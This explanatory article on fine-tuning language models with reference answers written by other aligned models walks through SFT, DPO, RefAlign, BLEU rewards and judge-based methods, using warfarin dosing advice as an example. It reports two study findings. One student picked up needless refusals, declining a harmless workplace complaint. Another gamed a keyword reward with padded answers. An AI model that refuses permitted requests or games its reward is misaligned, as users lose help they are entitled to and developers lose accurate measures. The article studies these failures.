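# Using Reference Answers from Other Aligned Language Models to Guide Fine-Tuning

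## Reference answers and why another model may write them

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, using a smaller set of examples, so that it answers in a desired way. Many fine-tuning methods need reference answers, which are written answers to prompts that training uses either as targets or as the standard for scoring. A person can write them, or the developer can take them from another language model that has already been fine-tuned, called the source model. The model being trained is called the student. Using a source model is cheap and fast, but the student may pick up the source model's errors and habits along with its good answers.

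*Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) collected four answers to the question "Can I drink alcohol while taking warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and alcohol can raise the risk of bleeding in people who take it. A clinical pharmacist wrote one of the answers from clinical guidelines and reference works, and a cardiologist reviewed and finalised it. Their answer limits the patient to one or two servings a day, defines a serving (12 ounces of beer, 5 of wine or 1.5 of spirits) and warns against drinking a lot in a short time, which can disturb the INR, a blood-test measure of clotting, and lead to serious bleeding.

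The other three answers came from chatbots. ChatGPT-4.5 allowed one or two drinks "occasionally", DeepSeek-V3 allowed most people no more than one a day, and Gemini Pro 2.5 gave no figure and referred the patient to a doctor. Two more pharmacists, who did not know the source of each answer, gave the expert-written answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy and each chatbot answer 4, which means minor imprecision but no clinically significant error. By that standard, all four could serve as reference answers. But a student would learn a different drinking limit from each answer except Gemini's, which gives none.

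A crowd worker, who does small paid tasks online and has no qualification in the subject, could also supply an answer, probably by rewording official advice. This is workable when the advice is clear. For example, the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* says that patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. The task is harder when the worker has to decide which warnings a patient most needs.

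### How a language model learns to answer

In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue a passage about warfarin, but it has no particular tendency to answer a patient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a sequence of further training steps that much later work follows or simplifies. OpenAI applied these steps to the pretrained GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

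Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y^*$ made of tokens $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to a token. At each position the student has the prompt and the reference answer so far as input, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the reference answer. In this standard form the loss gives the figure in "one to two servings a day" no more weight than any other token.

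People can also teach a model by marking which of two answers to a prompt is better, which produces a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a single reward has no meaning on its own.

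Reinforcement learning then puts the reward to use. The student writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training of this kind is on-policy, because the answers come from the student itself. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the student drifts away from a frozen copy of itself, the starting copy. (Many papers call this copy the "reference model", although it has nothing to do with reference answers.)

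Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to the starting copy.

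A developer who has taken a model through steps like these usually calls it aligned, meaning trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In the wording Ouyang and colleagues adopted, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm. Training a model toward these aims does not guarantee that any single answer meets them. InstructGPT learned from its labelers' preferences, and during training the labelers put helpfulness first when the aims conflicted. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT still made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

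Later models are far more accurate, but aligned models still give wrong answers, particularly in narrow subjects. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, several models tested on China's licensing examination for pharmacists made up drug names, dosages or adverse reactions when a question was obscure or detailed. Developers are also least likely to have an expert at hand for obscure questions.

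### How training uses a reference answer

The most direct way to use the chosen answer is to pair it with the warfarin question and run SFT on the pair. The student learns the answer's content along with its phrasing, length and omissions. With Gemini's answer as the target, it would learn to refer the patient to a doctor without naming a limit. The source model's instructions also affect what the student learns. Khan and colleagues had asked the chatbots for 50 to 100 words in short, reassuring sentences at a fifth-grade reading level, and SFT on those answers would push the student towards that style.

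With a similarity reward, the student samples several of its own answers to the warfarin question, a metric scores how closely each one matches the reference answer, and reinforcement learning makes the closer ones more probable. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average score of the sampled answers from each score, so an answer is reinforced only if it scores above that average. Zhao, Xu and colleagues favor the method partly because it needs only one good answer per prompt, and nobody has to select rejected answers or build pairs. Where they had no human answers, they used those of a large model. The method's weakness is that an answer can match the reference closely and still be wrong. An answer that repeats the expert's sentences but changes the limit to five servings could score above a correct answer in different words.

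The reference answer can also go to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge the prompt, two candidate answers and the reference answer. They instructed it to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it. The judge's verdicts supply preference pairs for DPO. If DeepSeek's answer were the reference for the warfarin question, a judge following these instructions might well mark down a student for writing "one to two servings a day", which the cardiologist had approved.

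A model can instead turn the reference answer into a rubric, a list of separate criteria, often with weights. For warfarin, the criteria might be that an answer states a daily limit, defines a serving, warns against binge drinking and mentions the INR. Khan and colleagues' graders cited these points when they explained their ratings. A rubric keeps the substance of the reference answer, including its gaps, but not its wording. DeepSeek's answer has no explicit warning about binge drinking, so a rubric writer who relied on it alone could easily leave that criterion out.

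### When experts are unavailable

Price is the most obvious reason to use a source model. For a training experiment with an LLM judge, Shi and colleagues paid about 40 US dollars for 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, or less than a tenth of a cent per answer. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI had paid at least 300 people 100 dollars an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each. At that rate, 60,000 answers would cost 12 million dollars.

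The comparison overstates the gap, because the two sets of questions differ. For one of OpenAI's questions, biologists had to survey laboratory methods for measuring the effects of gene variants, weigh each, and recommend one for a budget under 50,000 dollars. Shi and colleagues took their prompts from a general collection of instructions, and a pharmacist could surely answer the warfarin question in much less than two hours. Other specialists charge more, however. Recruiters were offering attorneys up to 400 dollars an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

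Some source models cost more than DeepSeek-V3. The cost estimates in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) are for a simpler job, labelling the opinions in a text, but they show how widely prices vary. Per example, a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent and GPT-5.2 Pro about 36 cents, while three crowd workers together cost 41 pence. At 36 cents each, 60,000 answers would cost 21,600 dollars, still a small fraction of what experts would cost.

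A project can need more expert work than its experts have time to do, even when it has the money to pay them. For *ProMedical* (2026), ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, compared pairs of medical answers and checked them against a rubric. Each pair took a physician about half an hour and paid 4 dollars. At that pace, judging 60,000 pairs would take all ten physicians about a year and a half of full-time work, not including the time to write the answers.

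Writing long answers from scratch is slower still. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese news feature from 凤凰网, describes several hundred people who worked for the data company Mercor. For each task, they wrote a question a user might ask, an ideal answer, and then detailed criteria for such an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

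Even fewer people can write reference answers in rare specialties or in languages with few speakers. A developer who wants warfarin advice in such a language has to find a pharmacist who writes it well, and may not find one. A source model will produce an answer within seconds. But more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and if the source model's training was similarly skewed, its answers in that language deserve less trust than its English ones.

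Well-funded laboratories still hire experts. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, reported that annualized revenue from AI training at Handshake, one of the companies that recruit lawyers, doctors and PhD holders for this work, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Whether experts are "unavailable" therefore depends a good deal on budget, and a university group with a few hundred dollars has fewer options than OpenAI.

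### Early history, 2022 to 2023

People wrote the reference answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful content. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts, the reward-model set 33,000 and the reinforcement-learning set 31,000. The contractors were careful generalists, so their demonstrations were not expert answers like the pharmacist's reply on warfarin.

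*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) used a model to write most of its instruction data. The paper argued that such data is hard to produce by hand because inventing tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise. Starting from 175 tasks of their own, the team repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight sample instructions, had it write new ones and then the answers, and filtered out near-duplicates. This gave 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. When one of the team checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a test of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Most of the gain probably came from learning to respond to an instruction at all, since the original GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive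 text and did not stop when it should.

In Self-Instruct, the source model and the student were the same unaligned model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used two different models in *Alpaca*. They simplified the Self-Instruct procedure, had OpenAI's aligned text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions and answers for under 500 dollars, and ran SFT on Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B for less than 100 dollars more. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca also learned to write short answers like those of text-davinci-003. It made things up more readily, for example wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca was restricted to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from developing competing models.

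Reference answers that improved a student model in 2023 could make a stronger one worse two years later. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already aligned by its developer, on the Alpaca data. Its length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark fell from 22.9% to 10.8%, and its answers shrank to about a quarter of their former length.

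### Two neighbouring practices

Researchers, including Shi and colleagues, often call SFT on a source model's answers distillation. The word also refers to a different technique, training the student on the source model's token probabilities. For example, after "limit alcohol to", a source model might give "one" a probability of 0.6 and "two" a probability of 0.3. The student then trains on both numbers, along with those for every other candidate token, whereas a reference answer provides only the word the source model produced. Probabilities therefore carry more information per token, but the developer needs access to them, and the method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Training on reference answers requires only the text, which is all that Taori and colleagues collected.

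A developer can also use an aligned model only to rank answers. The model compares two of the student's answers about warfarin and picks the better one, and the developer uses that choice as a preference pair or to train a reward model. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which usually involves no reference answer. The ranking model's choices influence the student, but the model never writes an alcohol limit for the student to copy or for a judge to check answers against.

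## Training experiments that reward similarity to a model's answer

Zhao and colleagues' method, RefAlign, trains a model with a similarity reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *BLEUBERI* using BLEU, an old and fairly crude metric that counts shared words and phrases. Both groups took many of their references from other language models and reported that their students performed roughly as well as students trained with a reward model. The evidence is fairly good for general chat benchmarks but weaker for subjects like medicine, where one wrong number can do harm even if the rest of the answer closely matches the reference.

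### RefAlign step by step

For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, the student writes $K$ answers. In most of the experiments $K$ is only 2. BERTScore, the metric that usually worked best, then compares each answer $y$ with the reference. A small separate language model converts every token of both texts into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. For each token in the reference, BERTScore finds the closest token in the student's answer, and recall is the average of these best matches:

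$$R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*) = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{j=1}^{|y^*|} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{w}^*_j .$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector for the $i$th token of the answer and $\mathbf{w}^*_j$ is the vector for the $j$th token of the reference. Recall is high when everything in the reference has a close counterpart in the answer, and extra material in the answer does not lower it. BERTScore also defines a precision score, which would fall when the student adds unrelated material, but RefAlign's reward does not use it.

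The reward multiplies recall by a factor that slightly favours short answers:

$$R(y, y^*) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{C + |y|}\right) R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*),$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $C$ is a constant. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the $K$ answers, which gives each answer its advantage:

$$A(y, y^*) = R(y, y^*) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} R(y_i, y^*).$$

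RefAlign clips the advantage $A$ to a narrow range, from −0.1 to 0.1 in the general experiment, so that no single answer dominates an update. It then changes the student's parameters in the direction $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the whole answer when $A$ is positive and lowers it when $A$ is negative. It needs neither a reward model nor a copy of the starting model.

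Suppose $K = 2$ and $C = 40$. The first answer has a recall of 0.80 and a length of 200 tokens, so its reward is $0.80 \times (1 + 1/240) \approx 0.803$. The second has a recall of 0.70 and a length of 150 tokens, so its reward is $0.70 \times (1 + 1/190) \approx 0.704$. The mean reward is about 0.754, so the advantages are about +0.05 and −0.05, and clipping changes neither. With two samples, the closer match always gets a positive advantage and the other a negative one, even if both answers are right or both are wrong.

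The length factor hardly matters here, since the advantages would be +0.05 and −0.05 without it. At a recall of 0.75, doubling an answer from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.0014. The longer answer therefore earns a higher reward if its extra 200 tokens raise recall by as little as 0.002. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the factor had only a marginal effect on length, and that longer answers have more chances to match words in the reference.

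### Results on general instructions

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions. They had no good human answers to these prompts, so they used a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write three answers to each and kept the one that did best in an automated comparison. The student models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

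The table below compares RefAlign with SFT on the same references and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on preference pairs without a copy of the starting model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent against a fixed opponent, and MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10. A GPT-4 model judged all three benchmarks. Length is the average number of characters in the AlpacaEval answers.

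| Student and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,518 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT on the references | 21.0 | 20.9 | 2,010 | 15.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, RefAlign | 31.5 | 34.9 | 2,379 | 18.3 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 2,091 | 21.0 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO on similarity-ranked pairs | 35.9 | 40.7 | 2,492 | 24.1 | 6.9 |
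| Llama-3-8B, before training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 1,977 | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT on the references | 32.5 | 33.8 | 2,066 | 23.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, RefAlign | 38.9 | 47.0 | 2,433 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 1,829 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO on similarity-ranked pairs | 39.3 | 47.0 | 2,377 | 32.9 | 7.0 |

The comparison with SFT is the best controlled, because both methods used the same reference answers. RefAlign scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with both students. On MT-Bench, it scored slightly higher with Llama but lower with Mistral (6.6 versus 6.9 for SFT). Overall, these students learned more from having their own attempts scored against Llama-3.3's answers than from copying those answers.

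SimPO beat RefAlign on Arena-Hard with both students. It also had a higher length-controlled win rate, by a very small margin for Mistral and by almost six points for Llama. RefAlign led in the raw win rate with Llama, 47.0 to 40.5, so correcting for length reverses that result. Zhao and colleagues took the SimPO scores from the original SimPO paper, where a small ranking model had labelled the preference pairs, rather than training those students themselves. RefAlign used a 70-billion-parameter source model that was not used to train the SimPO students, so its near-parity with SimPO may be due as much to the source model as to the reward.

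The rows for similarity-ranked pairs come closer to isolating the effect of the reward, although they also rely on Llama-3.3's references. In these runs, the similarity metric chose the better and worse answer in each pair, and SimPO then trained the model on those pairs. Mistral got its best results in the table with this method, though it only tied with SFT on MT-Bench. Llama did worse than with ordinary SimPO on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval.

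RefAlign lengthened Mistral's answers by 57% and Llama's by 23%. Both students' answers were a little over 2,000 characters long after SFT on the same references and about 2,400 after RefAlign. Copying the length of Llama-3.3's answers therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, and the recall score probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Safety training with two sets of references

In the safety experiment, each prompt had two reference answers, a more helpful one $y^*$ and a more harmless one $s^*$. Zhao and colleagues scored every student answer against both, computed an advantage for each, and combined them as

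$$A_{\text{all}} = A_{\text{help}} + \alpha A_{\text{harm}},$$

with $\alpha = 4$, so that harmlessness counted four times as much. Where one reference filled both roles, they set $\alpha$ to 0 and used a single advantage. The student was a copy of Alpaca-7B.

The experiment used two sets of references. The first held 41,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which each prompt comes with two answers and labels for which is better and which is safer. For the second, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote two new answers to each of the dataset's 38,000 distinct prompts and labeled which was more helpful and which was more harmless.

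The test consisted of 83 inappropriate questions, such as how to publish someone's private details online, in 14 categories. GPT-4o compared each student's answers with those of Beaver-v3.0, an Alpaca model that had gone through three rounds of reinforcement learning with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people supplied the data for that training by ranking two answers to a prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

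The student trained with the first set of answers beat Beaver-v3.0 on harmlessness for 12 of the 83 questions (14.46%). The student trained with Llama's answers won on 40 (48.19%), tied on 19 and lost on 24. The difference between the two reference sets is much too large for chance. The evidence that the second student was safer than Beaver-v3.0 is only modest, since chance would produce a gap at least as wide as its 40–24 split, excluding ties, about 6% of the time.

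The first set did not make the student safer by this test. On harmlessness, Alpaca-7B won 14 questions and lost 53 before training, and won 12 and lost 62 afterwards. It did become more helpful, going from 11 wins to 32. One possible reason harmlessness did not improve is that Zhao and colleagues required only one safe answer per entry when they filtered the data, so the more helpful reference could still be harmful.

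Models wrote both sets of answers, so this does not compare human answers with a model's. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that three small Llama models fine-tuned on the Alpaca data wrote the dataset's answers. A team of more than 28 annotators, working with an AI model, then judged them. People therefore helped select the references in the first set, but the references came from models in the same family as the student, not from experts.

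When both answers in a pair are bad, choosing between them cannot produce a good one. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which one answer puts the speed of sound at 770 metres per second (it is roughly 340 in air) and the other puts it "between 20C and 40C". The labels marked the first as better and the second as safer. In another example, a user asks for their bank balance and both answers invent one. The labels marked the answer of $105.39 as both better and safer than the answer of $50.

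So the increase from 14.46% to 48.19% measures the gain from replacing weak models' answers with those of a much stronger model. It does not show how Llama's answers would compare with a safety specialist's. Zhao and colleagues call human-written references the gold standard in theory but did not test any.

Smaller choices also affected the results substantially. Using METEOR, a word-matching metric that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, cut the harmlessness win rate with Llama's references to 28.92%. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on summarising in which METEOR failed as a direct reward. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of two lowered the win rate to 42.68%, and using the helpfulness reward instead of the group average as the baseline for harmlessness lowered it to 27.71%.

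### Refusals that the student took from Llama

Zhao and colleagues also scored answers to about 3,000 of the dataset's evaluation prompts with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. A higher reward means a more helpful answer, and a lower cost means a more harmless one. Training with Llama's references cut the average cost from 2.1 to −4.2. Beaver-v3.0 had an average cost of −4.9, so it was the safer of the two by this measure, contrary to GPT-4o's judgement. The scores may be biased towards Beaver-v3.0, however, because it was also trained as part of the Safe RLHF project.

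When plotted by reward and cost, the RefAlign student's answers tended to form two clusters. Answers in one cluster were harmless but unhelpful, with low cost and low reward. Zhao and colleagues attributed this cluster to the reference answers from Llama, which often responded to inappropriate training prompts with a sentence that begins "I cannot". Because these refusals are short, a student answer that opens with a refusal covers most of the reference, so it gets high recall and training reinforces it.

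Many of these refusals were surely right. One training prompt, for example, asked how to launder money from drug sales. But the RefAlign student also used the language of refusal with a user who only wanted to complain to management about an insult. It said it could not provide specific advice on how to do so, then gave sensible advice, such as writing down what happened and who saw it. The Safe RLHF reward model scored the answer −3.04 for helpfulness. This is one example, and Zhao and colleagues did not count needless refusals across ordinary questions, so it is unknown how common they were.

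### Training a student to state its confidence

RefAlign can also train a student to say how sure it is. The student gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and earns an extra reward when answers more similar to the reference also have higher confidence. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.633 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B. CONQORD, an earlier method that uses a reward model, reached 0.186. With Mistral-7B, CONQORD did better, at 0.023 against RefAlign's 0.145. The references in this experiment were the chosen answers from CONQORD's dataset, so the results provide little evidence about using a source model.

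### BLEU as the reward

BLEU comes from machine translation. It compares sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right),$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ otherwise, where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the answer. Padding lowers every $p_n$, so BLEU discourages both very short and very long answers.

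Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU matches human preferences. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models, and had several language models write reference answers. With references from five models, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time, and two strong reward models matched it about 76 to 78% of the time.

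Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave agreement of over 72%, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which was worse than judging by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a far stronger model, but its references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about four and a half times as long as the answers compared with them. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent mathematical answers can look quite different.

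Chang and colleagues trained the student with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using groups of eight answers. Like RefAlign, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, but it also divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they selected the 5,000 on which the untrained student's BLEU was lowest. People wrote 45.2% of the pool's reference answers, and language models wrote the rest.

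Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with a reward model. It reached only 35.3 with random rewards, so the gain came from the metric and not just from running GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 30.1 to 33.8 with BLEU and to 36.2 with the reward model. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with BLEU than with the reward model (32.2 versus 31.6).

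The case against plain SFT is weaker. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 40.0 after SFT on the same 5,000 prompts, but SFT had gone through the data once, in far fewer steps than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT the same number of steps, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.8 and Qwen2.5-3B reached 37.7, both higher than with BLEU. With Llama, the two methods scored nearly the same. The paper notes that no comparison of such different procedures is fully fair, but these results do not show that a BLEU reward makes better use of a reference answer than SFT does.

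In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only the references. The pool's original mixture of human and model answers gave the best average, 45.3. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, Claude 42.4, Llama-3.1-8B 41.9 and DeepSeek-V3 41.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then top of the Chatbot Arena ranking, gave 34.6, hardly better than no training. Its answers averaged 670 tokens, but the training setup cut the student's answers off at 512, so the student often could not have matched their length. A developer who picks the highest-ranked source model without checking the length of its answers could get almost no improvement from training.

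Chang and colleagues then had each claim in the students' answers checked against web search results. On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B made better-supported claims than the students trained by SFT or with the reward model. On the third, it did about as well as the reward-model student. In a blind comparison of 120 answer pairs by two co-authors, one judged the BLEU student's answer at least as good as the reward-model student's 67.5% of the time, and the other did so 52.5% of the time.

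Some new habits did not come from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B student began 51.6% that way, although the word appeared in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's pretraining. The reward-model students had a similar tendency to use "Sure!".

### Later versions in 2026

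In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found BLEU much less useful than Chang and colleagues did. With GPT-4o-mini's answers as references, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.6 on five benchmarks after training with a BLEU reward, and 36.3 after SFT on the same 10,000 prompts. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 23.8 with BLEU and 26.7 with SFT. The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in one of Chang and colleagues' tests, training on 1,000 random prompts gave a score of 40.7, compared with 45.3 for the 1,000 hardest. The 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, which is below the untrained student's score.

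Their own reward, RLVRR, looks only at selected parts of the reference. A language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and then picks short keywords from the reference for each one. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. For each of the $M$ key points, the score compares the sequence of keywords in the reference, $K_z^m$, with the sequence in the student's answer, $K_y^m$:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}.$$

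LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. Repeating keywords lengthens the student's sequence, which raises the denominator. Small programs, also written by a language model, check the answer's length and formatting against the reference, and the final reward is the average of the two parts.

RLVRR scored 39.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 38.5 for SFT on ten times as many prompts. But the design is fragile. When Jiang and colleagues simply measured the share of keywords present, the 3B student's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the student learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

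BERTScore is also still used as a reward. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it as part of a larger reward. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tried it alone, on the unusual task of reconstructing a text from a model's internal activations. DPO on pairs ranked by BERTScore slightly lowered the scores for both gist and detail, while DPO on pairs ranked by an LLM judge raised them substantially. Shi and colleagues also found that, on ordinary instructions, a judge given the reference produced better students than BERTScore or BLEU did.

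### A close match with the wrong dose

A similarity reward does not account for which words in the reference matter most, or whether they are true. Suppose a source model mistakenly writes, "Limit alcohol to five servings a day and avoid binge drinking while taking warfarin." The cardiologist approved a limit of one or two. The student samples two answers. Both replace "binge" with "heavy", but one keeps "five" and the other has "two". Ignoring punctuation, the answer with the dangerous limit has a BLEU score of 0.78 and the correct one has 0.53, so training reinforces "five". The gap is this large because changing one word also breaks the match for every longer phrase that contains it.

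Even if the reference gives the correct "two servings", a copy of the sentence with "two" changed to "five" still scores 0.78, while the correct answer "On warfarin, keep to two servings a day and do not binge" scores 0.38.

BERTScore would probably be less sensitive to the number, since "two" and "five" play the same role in the sentence and tend to have similar vectors. This weakens both the push towards a wrong dose in the reference and the protection that a correct reference offers. The paper that introduced the metric, *BERTScore* (2019), reports high similarity for a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday", and a failure to match 5ft 11in with 1.80 metres, which is the same height.

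Medical tests support the same conclusion. For *MedMeta* (2026), six model setups wrote conclusions from sets of medical studies, once from the real studies and once from negated versions, which led to false conclusions. The true and false conclusions got nearly the same BERTScores. For example, o4-mini's conclusions averaged 0.835 with the real studies and 0.840 with the negated ones. The false conclusions scored higher in four of the six setups, but all the differences were about the size of the statistical error.

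Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Fluency* that standard text metrics routinely fail to penalise a spine report that puts a finding at the wrong vertebra. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives an example even closer to the warfarin case: directions on a pharmacy label can get high BLEU and METEOR scores with "every 4 hours" in place of "every 12 hours".

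Zhao and colleagues argue that similarity nonetheless tracks preference well enough to train on. For each of 600 prompts, they had a model write three answers, then added a fourth that was either rejected or meaningless. BERTScore and a reward model each picked the best of the four, and GPT-4o compared the picks. With answers from Mistral-7B, BERTScore's pick won 20.2% of the time and tied 53.5%, which the paper reports as "wins or is equal" roughly 70% of the time. But the reward model's pick won the other 26.3%, and the ties include cases where both picked the same answer. They repeated the test with five versions of BERTScore and two models to write the answers, and the reward model won more often than BERTScore in nine of the ten combinations.

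Zhao and colleagues also draw on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences, where the chosen and rejected answers have an average BERTScore of only 0.054, close to what two random sentences would get. They infer that good and bad answers differ a lot, so an answer that resembles the chosen one is likely to be good. But two good answers to the same prompt may differ just as much, and the metric would then give one of them an undeservedly low score. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which such metrics correlated poorly with human preferences on long answers.

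Chang and colleagues have the better evidence on factual accuracy. In one of their examples, the reference gives the world population in 2000 as 6.1 billion, and BLEU favours the answer with that figure over one with 6.955 billion. Their BLEU-trained students made better-supported claims, which suggests that BLEU favours the more accurate answer often enough to matter. The student's sample closest to a good reference usually shares more of its facts as well as its wording, and over thousands of prompts that is enough to improve the average answer.

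A rare but serious error can barely change an average, though, and neither group planted wrong facts in the references to test whether the student would learn them. For warfarin advice, a developer would need to check the numbers in the references before training and in the student's answers afterwards, because a high similarity score doesn't show that either set is correct.

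## Training experiments in which a judge or a rubric uses the reference

An LLM judge can check whether an answer gives the same alcohol limit as the reference, even if the two are worded differently. BLEU and BERTScore cannot do this reliably. Shi and colleagues built a judge, RefEval, around such checks and trained students on its choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had a model turn each reference into a rubric. Both methods beat SFT on the same references by a wide margin. However, a wrong reference can make a judge perform worse than it would with none, and nearly all the reported gains are in scores from other LLM judges.

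### How RefEval uses the reference

The judge must pick the better of two candidate answers. Shi and colleagues tell the judge that the reference is "effective and factually correct" and ask it to check facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference a good answer, and assess how closely each candidate matches it.

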